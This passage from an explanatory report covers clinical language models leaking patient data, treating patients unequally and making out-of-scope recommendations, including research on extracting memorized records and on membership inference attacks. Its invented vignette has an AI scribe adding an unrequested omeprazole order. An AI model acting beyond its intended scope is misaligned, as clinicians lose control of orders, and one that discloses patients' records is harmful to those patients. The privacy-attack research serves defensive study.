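# Data leakage, discriminatory outputs and out-of-scope recommendations in clinical language models

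## What are clinical language models, and what are the three failures?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of writing. A clinical language model is any language model that people use for a medical task, whether its maker built it for medicine or sells it as a general assistant. The term covers both the product a hospital buys to write visit notes and the ordinary chatbot on a patient's phone.

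The best-known failure of clinical language models is that they make things up. Three other failures can occur even when every fact is right: a model can reveal a patient's private information, treat patients differently for no clinical reason, or recommend something outside the use its maker offers it for.

### What people use them for

Many hospitals already use language models routinely to draft clinical notes. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* defines an ambient scribe as a tool that records the conversation between patient and clinician, with consent, and uses a language model to turn the recording into a draft note that the clinician reviews, edits and signs. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that by June 2025, 1,744 (62.6%) of the 2,784 US hospitals that keep their records in software from Epic, the country's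 largest vendor, had adopted such a tool or were installing one. This count includes every hospital in a health system that had a scribe anywhere, so the share of hospitals with one in daily use is probably lower.

British figures are harder to reconcile. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, found that 40% of 598 general practitioners used a scribe, while *Ambient AI in primary care* puts the figure at 14% of 1,003 in August 2025. Fast growth and differences in who answers an online survey about AI could each explain part of the gap. Of the 141 users in the August survey, 32% encountered errors often or always.

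In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 72% of US respondents had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts doctors who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), which is a form of advice to the clinician. Respondents also used AI for visit notes and billing codes (28%), summaries of patients' charts (28%), draft replies to patients (19%) and help with diagnosis (17%).

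*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a search tool that Duke University built and runs inside its hospitals' Epic health record system. A clinician opens one patient's chart, types an instruction such as "summarize this admission", and gets an answer in which each claim links to the note or result that supports it. Between September 2025 and August 2026, 2,635 users ran 80,465 tasks on 37,002 patient records. Summaries made up 40.4% of the tasks, retrieval of documented facts 15.9% and drafting 15.7%.

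Duke describes Scout as a tool that does not diagnose or recommend treatment. Yet 14.7% of the tasks fell into a class that Yeh and colleagues call "evaluate or derive", which includes calculations, risk assessments and recommendations. Among registered nurses, the share was 43.4%. These figures are hard to interpret because the class groups simple scores with treatment recommendations, and because a second language model assigned the labels after reading only the prompts, not Scout's answers. The figures show that users ask for more than retrieval when they can type any request, but they do not measure how often Scout gave advice outside its stated purpose. Users had also saved 752 prompts for repeated use, only two of which had completed the health system's full approval.

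Staff at a European university hospital made similar use of an assistant that runs on the hospital's own computers. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports 1,028 users and 14,910 conversations in five months, again mostly for finding information and preparing documents. General-purpose products are entering hospitals too. In September 2026, *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) covered hospital executives' reactions to a new link between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic.

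Patients also use chatbots directly, without going through a hospital. In a poll of 1,343 US adults by KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, 32% had used one for health advice in the past year. Of all adults, 13% had entered personal medical information such as test results, and 77% worried about the privacy of such information. Another poll that KFF (2026) ran in May found that 29% used chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. A scribe's draft goes to a clinician before anyone acts on it, whereas 58% of the people who asked a chatbot about their physical health told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

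The newest systems, called agents, are language models that can also operate other software, choosing the steps themselves. *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (HLTH, July 2026) describes two US health systems using agents for administrative tasks inside Epic. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, November 2026) reports that OpenAI is testing agents that navigate record systems and insurers' websites for companies including CVS Health and Cigna. These agents' tasks include referrals and requests for an insurer's approval before treatment. Epic is also exploring agents for routine visits, according to *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026).

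### Where patient information enters

A model's two sources of information are its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the text it receives during use.

Pretraining is the first and largest round of training, on books, journals, websites and social media. *Risks in large language models*, from Norway's Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet), counts patient records among the good sources for pretraining. Continued pretraining repeats this process on a narrower body of text, such as one hospital's notes. Fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of a particular task, such as visit transcripts paired with finished notes. A record used at any of these stages can leave traces in the model's weights. Researchers distinguish memorization, the retention of particular text or facts, from the learning of general patterns. Every copy of a model contains what it has memorized,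 even if the hospital later deletes the original record.

The prompt is everything the model reads before it answers, including standing instructions, the user's question and sometimes a transcript or chart. It affects that one answer but does not change the model's weights. Operators may still keep the prompt in logs after the conversation ends. Scout retained no memory from one task to the next, but Duke stored its prompts and responses in an index for sensitive health data. Prompts can also become training text. KFF notes that companies commonly train chatbots on users' conversations, though some have said they will not do so with their health products.

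In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a store of documents and copies the relevant passages into the prompt, and the model answers from them. The prompt then contains information that the user never typed and may not know is there. Helsedirektoratet gives the example of Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, which can access every document its user can access. An overly broad permission set years ago, harmless while nobody opened the file, can then lead to a disclosure.

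Agents extend retrieval by letting the model request information itself. The model writes a request, say for the laboratory results from March, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt. The model then answers or makes another request. Scout searches notes, results, medications and imaging reports in this way. Its median task used 0.39 million tokens (the fragments in which a model reads and writes text) among ordinary users and 0.63 million among the most intensive fifth, so even a one-line question can require the model to process a lot of text. Duke's security office spent early 2026 examining whether patient data could leave Duke or cross from one patient's task into another's. Its testers tried to extract other patients' data and failed, which is reassuring but covers only one system and one team's attacks. They also found that an earlier, standalone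 version of Scout relied on the Epic system to decide who could see which record and did not enforce that limit itself. The developers fixed this weakness before the wider launch.

Much of this material is protected health information (PHI). Under the US privacy law HIPAA, PHI is health information that can be tied to an identifiable person and is held by a healthcare provider, an insurer or a company working for them. The copy of a test result that a patient pastes into a consumer chatbot generally isn't PHI, because the chatbot's maker is usually none of these.

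### One visit, three failures

Grace Bailey, an invented patient aged 52, sees her doctor about a shoulder she hurt in a fall at work. The doctor examines it, prescribes the anti-inflammatory painkiller naproxen and agrees to write to her employer about lifting. An AI scribe records the visit and uses the recording and her chart to draft a summary in four parts: the visit note, the letter to her employer, a page of advice for her to take home and a list of orders for the doctor to sign.

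The letter mentions her bipolar disorder, which a psychiatrist diagnosed when she was 24. The diagnosis is correct and comes from her chart, but her manager does not need to know it. This is contextual leakage, which is the disclosure of information from the prompt or retrieved records to someone who should not receive it or for a purpose that does not justify it. The same sentence would be appropriate and even necessary in a referral to a psychiatrist, so a reviewer has to consider who will read the letter to find the error.

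Mrs Bailey's advice page says to take the naproxen when the pain is bad and to call if it has not eased in two weeks. Her ethnicity is recorded as Black Caribbean. Suppose the practice runs the same recording again with only that field changed, to White British, and the new page says to take regular doses and to call after three days if the pain disturbs her sleep. A sensible doctor might have written either page, but the difference between them is a failure if it has no clinical reason. Some differences do have one, and separate tests are needed to identify them. Comparing outputs after changing one attribute and keeping the clinical facts fixed is called a counterfactual audit. Many models choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to identical input, so an auditor has to repeat the comparison many times, or across many patients, before attributing the difference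 to the ethnicity field.

The list of orders also includes omeprazole, a drug that protects the stomach from naproxen. Many doctors would add it, but neither this doctor nor Mrs Bailey mentioned it. If the practice bought the tool to record what people decide in the room, this order is an out-of-scope recommendation, which means advice or action beyond a system's intended use, tested competence or legal authority, whether or not the advice is correct.

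Current designs could plausibly produce orders of this sort. The *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (2025) describes the basic task as finding the orders in a conversation ("i want to put you on some lasix") and entering them directly in the record. Epic's scribe, which went live in February 2026, queues up orders from the conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. Oracle Health's agent also uses the patient's earlier orders and the physician's favourites, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*. A tool with that information could propose omeprazole only because this doctor nearly always orders it with naproxen. Whether that proposal is out of scope depends on what the maker offers the tool for.

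Instructions to the model do not fully settle which orders it may add. A prompt in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) reads: "Never invent an order that the transcript does not imply." A pharmacist could argue that naproxen implies omeprazole. As a better safeguard, the same prompt requires the model to ask the clinician a clarifying question when an order seems missing or vague.

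Nothing in Mrs Bailey's documents is false, so her case differs from hallucination, which Helsedirektoratet describes as credible-looking information that is wrong, out of context or without basis in the training data. Duke's clinicians caught a factual error in April 2026, while evaluating a discharge-summary task in Scout. The model occasionally misread dose descriptions and added them up incorrectly, and the result looked plausible enough that only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot it. Duke then had the model copy medication details word for word and forbade dose calculations. Checking against the chart exposes an error like that, but it would find nothing wrong with the letter to Mrs Bailey's employer. For the same reason, an earlier Duke review that found no fabricated content in 187 of Scout's claims is good evidence about fabrication but doesn't show whether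 each reader should have seen each claim.

The boundary is not always clear. If the scribe wrote in the note that the doctor had prescribed omeprazole, the order would be out of scope and the note would also misreport the visit. Requiring the doctor's signature also doesn't protect equally against every failure. A careful reader can strike the diagnosis from the letter and the omeprazole from the list, but the advice page contains nothing to correct. Its fault is visible only when it is compared with a second page, which nobody in the clinic has any reason to produce.

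International guidance addresses all three failures in general terms. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) concerns large multi-modal models, which can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images. On privacy, WHO asks governments to use law and regulation to hold these models to ethical and human-rights standards, whatever a product's risks or benefits. On discrimination, it asks for independent audits after large-scale release, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. On scope, it asks developers to design models for well-defined tasks and make them accurate and reliable enough to do them. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, by Feier, Kocaman and colleagues at the medical-AI company John Snow Labs, finds warnings about the same three failures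 across guidance from WHO, the US standards institute NIST and the EU. It adds that few benchmarks turn such expectations into something a tester can measure.

### How to read the measurements

When testers do take measurements, they tend to use the same four quantities. Suppose a hospital tries out a program that scans outgoing letters for information the reader should not have. Experts have already read 1,000 letters and found that 50 of them contained a leak.

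| | Letters with a leak | Clean letters | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program raises an alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Program raises no alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real leaks that the program catches (45 of 50, or 90%). Specificity is the share of clean letters that it does not flag (855 of 950, also 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct (45 of 140, or 32%). It is low because clean letters outnumber leaking ones by 19 to 1, so a 10% error rate among them produces 95 false alarms, about two-thirds of the total. If half the 1,000 letters had leaks, the same program would raise 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, and its positive predictive value would be 90%. A positive predictive value from a test set that researchers have deliberately filled with failures may therefore be a poor estimate of the value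 in a clinic where failures are rare.

Most such programs give each letter a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a letter is flagged. A lower threshold catches more leaks but also flags more clean letters. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms among clean letters, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen leaking letter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If two leaking letters score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the leaking letter scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC does not depend on how common leaks are, so when leaks are rare, a program with an excellent AUROC can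 still raise many more false alarms than true ones.

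## Can a model trained on patient records reproduce them?

A model trained on patient records can reproduce them, though the evidence comes from research models. Given a few details about a patient, such a model can write out long passages of that patient's notes and reveal diagnoses that were not in the prompt. The results vary greatly with how often a passage appeared in the training data and how much the person asking already knows.

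Early results were reassuring. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Eric Lehman and colleagues tried to recover patients' names and conditions from a version of BERT that had been further trained on a research collection of hospital records. BERT is an early language model that fills in blanks in a text. According to *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026), filling in missing words and other simple probes recovered no meaningful amount of protected health information. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) notes that Lehman's team warned that more advanced attacks might do better. Today's models are also far larger, and they continue a text from where it stops, which makes it easier to reproduce a memorised one.

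### Why models memorize

During training, a program shows the model a passage, compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. The adjustment works the same way whether the token completes a common medical pattern (metformin in a note about type 2 diabetes) or a private fact (the year one woman broke her hip). Thousands of records reinforce the pattern, but only one patient's records reinforce the private fact, so it affects the weights only slightly unless it appears many times during training.

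Clinical notes are often repetitive because clinicians copy the previous note forward and edit it, so the same family history can appear at visit after visit. Training also usually runs through the whole collection more than once, with each run called an epoch. If a sentence appears in ten notes, the model trains on it thirty times in three epochs.

Ronaghi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general model with 9 billion weights, on 378,035 notes for three epochs. The training record shows the model starting to memorize the notes, because after the first epoch it improved only on patients it had already seen. Between the first epoch and the third, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token in those notes rose from about 83% to 89%. In notes from 566 patients kept out of training, that probability fell from 66% to 64%.

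### What appointment details can retrieve

Ronaghi and colleagues used notes from 26,948 patients at 192 small family practices in 44 US states. The notes still contained names and dates. The study included only patients with at least one of six sensitive entries in their records: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion or HIV.

Many earlier tests gave a model the start of a note and checked whether it produced the rest. Few intruders would have half a note, so Ronaghi and colleagues set up six tiers of prior knowledge. In the first, the tester knows only the patient's age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children, which an acquaintance might know. The second adds the patient's name, and the third adds part of the medication list. The fourth consists of appointment details that a billing clerk or anyone who sees a confirmation email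 could have: the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the latest visit, the clinician's name and the practice's location. The fifth adds the reason for the visit, and the sixth adds the clinician's account of the present illness. At each tier, the model wrote a note of up to 1,000 tokens.

The first measure was copied text, defined as any run of at least 30 consecutive tokens that also occurred in the same patient's training notes. Copied text made up 4.8% of the average generated note at the lowest tier and 85.6% at the highest, with the biggest increase at the appointment tier. At that tier, 95.9% of generated notes contained at least one copied passage. Those notes contained text from an average of 2.81 different notes in the patient's history, so details of one visit could retrieve text from several others.

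Matching misses a disclosure that is worded differently from the records, such as a mention of HIV drugs in a sentence that no clinician wrote. For the second measure, an LLM judge (a language model that grades another's output, here OpenAI's GPT-5) classified each generated note by whether it attributed the diagnosis to the patient. In a manual check of 300 notes, 19 of the judge's 51 positive verdicts were wrong, mostly because it had inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone. The team then reviewed all 1,084 positive verdicts on generated notes that rested on symptoms and overturned 890. Their published results use the corrected labels.

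A correct disclosure may be a guess, since age and sex alone make some diagnoses more likely than others. To separate guessing from memory, Ronaghi and colleagues assembled 400 patients for each diagnosis. The model had trained on the notes of half of them. Each half contained 100 patients whom the judge had labelled as having the diagnosis and 100 without it, matched on age, sex and number of notes. If the model does equally well on patients it never trained on, it is inferring the diagnosis from the prompt.

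The table gives the AUROC for the trained patients, where 0.5 is chance.

| What the tester knows | Abortion | HIV | Mean of all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public details | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Plus name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Plus medications | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Appointment details | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Plus reason for visit | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Plus account of present illness | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

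With public details, the model did no better on patients in its training data than on other patients. With names and medications, the mean gap was only 0.024. At the appointment tier it reached 0.223, and it was 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. The HIV comparison is the least reliable, because the two groups of patients with HIV had noticeably different sex ratios despite the matching. The last two rows cover somewhat different people, because at those tiers the team excluded anyone whose supplied text already referred to the diagnosis, so they don't show that extra knowledge helps the patient.

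These AUROC values cover only the generated notes that mention the diagnosis. At the appointment tier, that was 76 of 200 for abortion and 62 of 200 for HIV. Based on the published rates, the model correctly disclosed an abortion for roughly 58 of the 101 patients in the training data who had one on record, and wrongly for one patient who did not. For HIV, it correctly disclosed about 31 of 91 infections and made no false disclosures. The model therefore missed most of the HIV infections, but a reader would have had good reason to believe the diagnoses it did disclose.

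That reliability depends partly on the test group, in which about half the patients had the diagnosis. In the training collection, only 7.8% of patients had an abortion on record. At that prevalence, the same error rates would give a positive predictive value of about 83%, but this estimate is weak because it relies on a single false disclosure.

The 85.6% figure also requires careful interpretation, because much of the copied text was not private. At the appointment tier, 36% of the copied tokens were template language, such as the standard list of symptoms a patient denies. About 45% of the copied passages also occurred in other patients' notes, and 4.9% occurred in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. But most of what the model copied from the sections on past illness and present complaints was both medically revealing and specific to the patient.

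Suppose Mrs Bailey's practice had contributed her notes to a model like this one, and her manager had seen the appointment slip for her shoulder. The slip would give him everything in the fourth tier except perhaps her date of birth, which her employer would have on file. At that tier, the model's AUROC for bipolar disorder was 0.78, and every disclosure it made was correct.

Her manager would also need access to the model, and a practice can control that access. Other features of the experiment make it a severe test. The team trained on identifiable notes, while many developers remove names and dates first. They chose only patients with something sensitive to disclose. They tested a base model, which continues text. Further training as a chat assistant might make it reproduce less of its training data or, as the team notes, respond more readily to someone trying to extract private information.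 They tested the model from the third epoch, but a developer who cared about performance on new patients would have kept the one from the first.

Unlike the lower-tier prompts, the appointment-tier prompt looked like the opening of a stored note, so its format may account for part of the jump. Repeating the test with a wrong date or clinician would help separate the effect of format from that of content. Ronaghi and colleagues present their results as evidence that such leakage can happen, and warn against reading them as a general estimate of its size.

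### Hospital records and coded records

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies the same 30-token rule to hospital records from Yale. The team fine-tuned two models on 10,000 identifiable inpatient records to suggest diagnoses, which raised the accuracy of one model's first suggestion from 48.6% to 54.8%. They then gave the models the opening of a training record and checked the output for copied runs. With 50-token openings, 2.3% of one model's outputs and 4.6% of the other's contained a copied run. With 500-token openings, the shares were 28.2% and 30.5%.

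Before fine-tuning, the same two models scored 7.2% and 8.8% with 500-token openings. More than a quarter of the later matches may therefore not depend on memory of the patient, presumably because medical notes are so formulaic. Yale's 30% is not directly comparable with the 85.6% from the family practices, because Li and colleagues counted outputs that contain a copied run, whereas Ronaghi and colleagues counted copied tokens. The comparable figure from the family practices is 95.9%, which is still three times as high, even though the tester knew less. The Yale models were fine-tuned for a specific task, while Qwen went through continued pretraining on whole patient histories. In other experiments, Li and colleagues found that continued pretraining leaves more word-for-word text behind than fine-tuning does.

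The fine-tuned Llama model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information in 10,000 outputs. This count probably overstates the problem, because 2,212 of the pieces were dates or ages, some of which a model could guess from context. Another 901 were names, including doctors' names. A manual reading of 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the source notes was more worrying, because it found 98 sensitive details outside the usual list of identifiers. These included details such as substance use, a death in the family or an unusual treatment, which removing names would have left in place.

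Li and colleagues also tracked copying during training. It had risen substantially by the third or fourth epoch, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. By the tenth, accuracy had declined and the copying rate had gone from 7.5% to 11.6%. Stopping when accuracy peaks therefore avoids some memorization, but much of it happens while the model is still improving. Later training does not reliably erase memorized text. The Meditron model was tested before and after it was trained to answer exam questions, and up to 87% of the guideline passages that either version could recite could be recited by both. This is a reason to doubt that chat training alone would have fixed the model built from family-practice notes.

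Some models train on sequences of standard codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results, so they have no sentences to reproduce. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested one of these, EHRMamba2, which had trained on MIMIC-IV, a public set of de-identified hospital records. They removed any code that directly indicated a sensitive condition from a training patient's record, then gave the model part of what remained and had it continue the record. Given only the patient's age, the model predicted infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness little better than chance (AUROC 0.55 to 0.62). Given 50 codes, the model scored 0.72 to 0.75.

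An AUROC of 0.75 may reflect sound medical inference rather than memorization. One patient's results included a very low count of a particular immune cell, and the model often predicted HIV, as a doctor might. Another patient was 48, had a history of falls, and had gone to the emergency department and left soon afterwards. The model had much less evidence in this case, but it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations.

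Tonekaboni and colleagues devised a perturbation test for such cases. The tester changes one personal detail, here the patient's age, and keeps everything else the same. If the prediction persists at similar ages, the model is probably applying a general pattern, but if it disappears as soon as the age is wrong, the model may have memorised one person's history. The predictions persisted at similar ages in the two examples they plot, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse. The test does not need a comparison group of patients outside the training data, but it could miss memorisation if the model identified someone by an unusual combination of codes and ignored the age. When the team prompted the model with codes that occurred only once in the training data, two of the codes produced worrying predictions. Both codes were psychiatric or substance-related, so ordinary association might explain the predictions.

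### Detecting that a record was in the training data

Membership inference tests only whether a particular record was in the training data. The usual method relies on models' tendency to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on, which is the gap visible in Qwen's training record. The tester needs a copy of the record, or something close to it.

Knowing that a person's records were in the training data is sometimes enough to do harm. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts whether cancer immunotherapy will work. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so knowing that someone is in the data reveals their diagnosis. It would reveal very little if the model were trained on a whole region's patients.

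Membership inference attacks, which try to identify the data a model was trained on, have had weak results against clinical language models. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025, *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*) tested Llemr, a model that answers questions about patient records, on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training set and 10,000 from outside it. The attack's AUROC was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 100 of the outside pairs, it correctly flagged 146 of the training pairs. Paraphrasing the pairs made almost no difference, which matters because an outsider would rarely have the exact wording. More refined versions of the attack stayed below 0.55. Nemecek and colleagues call the study work in progress, and they did not try the stronger method of training imitation models to calibrate the attack.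 They also tested each pair separately, although many pairs may concern the same patient.

*The Model's Language Matters* (Mishra, Boutet and Magnana, 2026) used imitation models to detect whether medical texts in four languages had been in the training data, with AUROC values from 0.50 for Spanish to 0.57 for English. The languages ranked very differently on extraction. When prompted with five-word openings, the English model produced fewer than 1,000 distinct training passages and the Italian model more than 8,000. Membership was therefore easiest to detect in English, even though the English model copied least from short prompts, which is a good reason not to treat either measure as a general privacy score.

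Mishra and colleagues attribute the differences to the languages themselves, for instance greater redundancy in Italian. It is hard to tell from this experiment whether they are right, because each language had its own base model and the texts were public translations, not patient notes. Their third measure, counterfactual memorization, comes closest to isolating memory. It compares the error on a text between models that trained on it and otherwise similar models that did not. Most texts scored near zero, and 5% to 8% of the English and Italian ones showed a measurable effect. This measure requires training the model many times, which is feasible for a small classifier but takes a lot of computation for a model the size of Qwen.

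### Which patients are most exposed

An attack's average performance can hide a serious risk to a few patients. If an attack identifies 1% of the training patients with certainty and guesses about everyone else, its AUROC is 0.505, so close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing that the model looks safe on that measure alone.

*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) measured membership inference patient by patient. It found that attacks succeeded disproportionately often against patients from groups that were rare in the training data, whether by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex or type of scan. The attacks were almost free of error against some individuals, and the number of highly exposed patients grew substantially with the model's capacity.

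A plausible reason is that training on an unusual record changes a model more, and in ways more specific to that record. The model can already predict a typical record from similar ones, so training on that record changes little.

The study covers seven datasets of medical images, electrocardiograms and electronic health records, according to Nature Asia. It did not test language models that generate text, which Moritz Knolle told Physics World (2026) he plans to study next. It is also unclear from the abstract whether the inequality extends to attacks other than membership inference. Applying the finding to clinical language models is an extrapolation, though their size makes it a worrying one. An AUROC of 0.54 for Llemr doesn't show that every patient in its training data is safe.

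### Removing duplicates

Deduplication removes repeated copies of passages from the training data, so the model trains on each passage less often. Li and colleagues recommend it mainly to reduce useless memorization. They examined 400 passages that Meditron had memorized from clinical guidelines and found that 192 were the same website disclaimer.

The results from the family practices suggest that deduplication would only partly help with patient notes. Of the copied passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% occurred in more than one of that patient's notes. The other 62.5% occurred in only one, so exact deduplication would not have removed them. It would also miss a repeated paragraph in which a clinician had changed one dose, unless the software looks for near-matches. But removing near-matches could delete the changed dose, which may be the most useful thing in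 the note.

Deduplication could also make a model look safer than it is, because deleting templates that thousands of patients share would reduce the amount of text the model copies without protecting anyone. A developer should also check that the model discloses fewer diagnoses.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any one person's data can do to the finished model. The training procedure M includes some randomness, so the same data can produce slightly different models. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one person's data is missing from one of them. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

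Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much one person's data can change the likelihood of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. If both are 0, the person's data makes no difference, and the model can learn nothing from anyone. At ε = 1, the data can make a given outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. This maximum rises to 55 times at ε = 4 and 403 times at ε = 6.

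The formula also limits membership inference. The share of training patients that an attack correctly identifies cannot exceed e^ε times its false alarm rate, plus δ. If the attack wrongly flags 1% of patients outside the training data, a budget of ε = 1 caps the share it correctly identifies at about 2.7%. A budget of 4 raises the cap to about 55%, and a budget of 6 sets no effective limit because the formula gives a number above 100%.

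Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how training updates the model's weights. For each training example, the software calculates a gradient, which describes how to adjust the weights in response to that example. It shrinks any gradient above a fixed length, a step called clipping, to limit the influence of any one example. It then combines the gradients and adds random noise to hide the influence that remains.

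The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on what the developer counts as one example. If the developer protects single notes at ε = 1, a patient with 14 notes, the average in the family-practice collection, has a guarantee of only ε = 14. Removing all 14 notes means applying the formula 14 times, and the factors multiply to about 1.2 million. One patient in that collection had 151 notes. The patients with the most notes, often the sickest, would get the weakest protection. If clinicians had copied a fact into all of a patient's notes, removing any one note would also leave that fact in the others. To protect the patient, the software has to group all of a patient's notes and limit their combined influence, which means learning less from each note or adding more noise.

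### What privacy costs, and who pays

Georg Kaissis, an author of the *Nature* paper, told the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026) that differential privacy is a set of small modifications that do not affect the model's calculations. However, *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) reports a large loss of performance on clinical text. It compares four ways of training a model with 1 billion weights to assign diagnostic codes to discharge summaries. The best method trained a teacher model with differential privacy, then trained a second model to imitate it. At privacy budgets of 4 and 6, the second model reached at most 63% of the performance of a model trained without privacy protection.

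Membership inference attacks on these models did no better than chance. This result is far better than the guarantee given by privacy budgets of 4 and 6, which has to hold for the worst possible attack on the most vulnerable patient, whereas a test includes only the attacks someone tried. Dufour and Duncan treat the measured result as strong practical privacy. Knolle's findings are a reason to break the test results down by patient before relying on them.

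*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review of the field, reports that with a tight privacy budget (ε of about 1), training often fails to converge or accuracy drops sharply. Ramesh and Pruthi (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that language models trained with differential privacy hallucinate more, and that tighter budgets make this worse. The noise added in training spreads probability more evenly over the possible next words, including false ones. Facts that appear often in the training data are at less risk, so I expect facts about rare diseases to be affected most, though the paper's abstract does not report a test of this.

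Clipping gradients can itself reduce accuracy for under-represented patients. Suppose gradients are limited to length 1. A typical patient's gradient has length 1.25 and loses a fifth of its influence. A patient unlike the others requires a larger correction to the model, so their gradient might have length 5 and lose four-fifths. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) describes this effect for groups with larger gradients and proposes a smoother form of clipping, which reduced the gaps between groups in its experiments. The review likewise finds that differential privacy can widen demographic gaps unless developers act to prevent it, and that developers rarely make fairness a central aim of training.

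Differential privacy limits what a model learns about individuals, so it might also reduce the stereotypes the model learns. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found some support for this in general-purpose models, which showed less stereotyping in tests that scored prepared sentences. The improvement did not carry over consistently to writing text or answering questions, the tasks clinicians and patients use these models for.

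The patients whose data an ordinary model exposes most may therefore also be the ones served worst by a model trained with differential privacy. The evidence for both effects comes largely from outside clinical text, so a hospital that trains on its own notes would have to measure both for each patient group. Few hospitals seem able to do this yet, since Physics World reports that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy tools.

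## Can a model disclose records it is shown while working?

A model can disclose a patient's record it never trained on, because anything in the prompt can reappear in the answer. Deduplication and differentially private training don't prevent this, because they protect only training data.

Investigators may not be able to tell from the output alone where a leaked detail came from. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) tried to extract contact details that three older, non-medical models had memorized from company emails. Between 29% and 53% of the apparent leaks were already in the text the models had been given. An investigator who doesn't check that text could blame the training data for a fault in retrieval.

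### Routes out of the system

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews 72 papers on privacy in retrieval-augmented generation. These systems find relevant passages by comparing lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage and the question. Data can leak from the document store, the retrieved passages, the answer or the questions users type. The right place for a safeguard depends on what the later steps need. If the system needs a patient's name to find the right passages, removing names from the store would break the search, so the protection has to come after retrieval.

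Records can also leak through memory. A 2026 review, *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, warns that a shared assistant with poorly separated sessions could reveal one patient's details during another patient's visit. It also warns that the temporary copies of a conversation that a model keeps in computer memory could expose a whole consultation to technicians during debugging. The review gives no rate for either risk.

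Agents can also disclose records outside their answers to the user. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated record system, gives them tools to search test results, medications and notes, and to create orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. An agent could therefore give the user a harmless answer but put a sensitive detail in a referral.

### Who may tell whom

A disclosure is a leak only if the information should not have gone to that recipient. One way to decide this is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should move according to the norms of the setting in which people share it (*Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, 2004). *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a medical consultation, where it is appropriate to discuss a patient's physical condition but not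 their salary. Other norms govern where the information may go next.

Chim, Pearson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation*, list five elements of any flow of information: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Changing one element can turn a proper disclosure into a violation.

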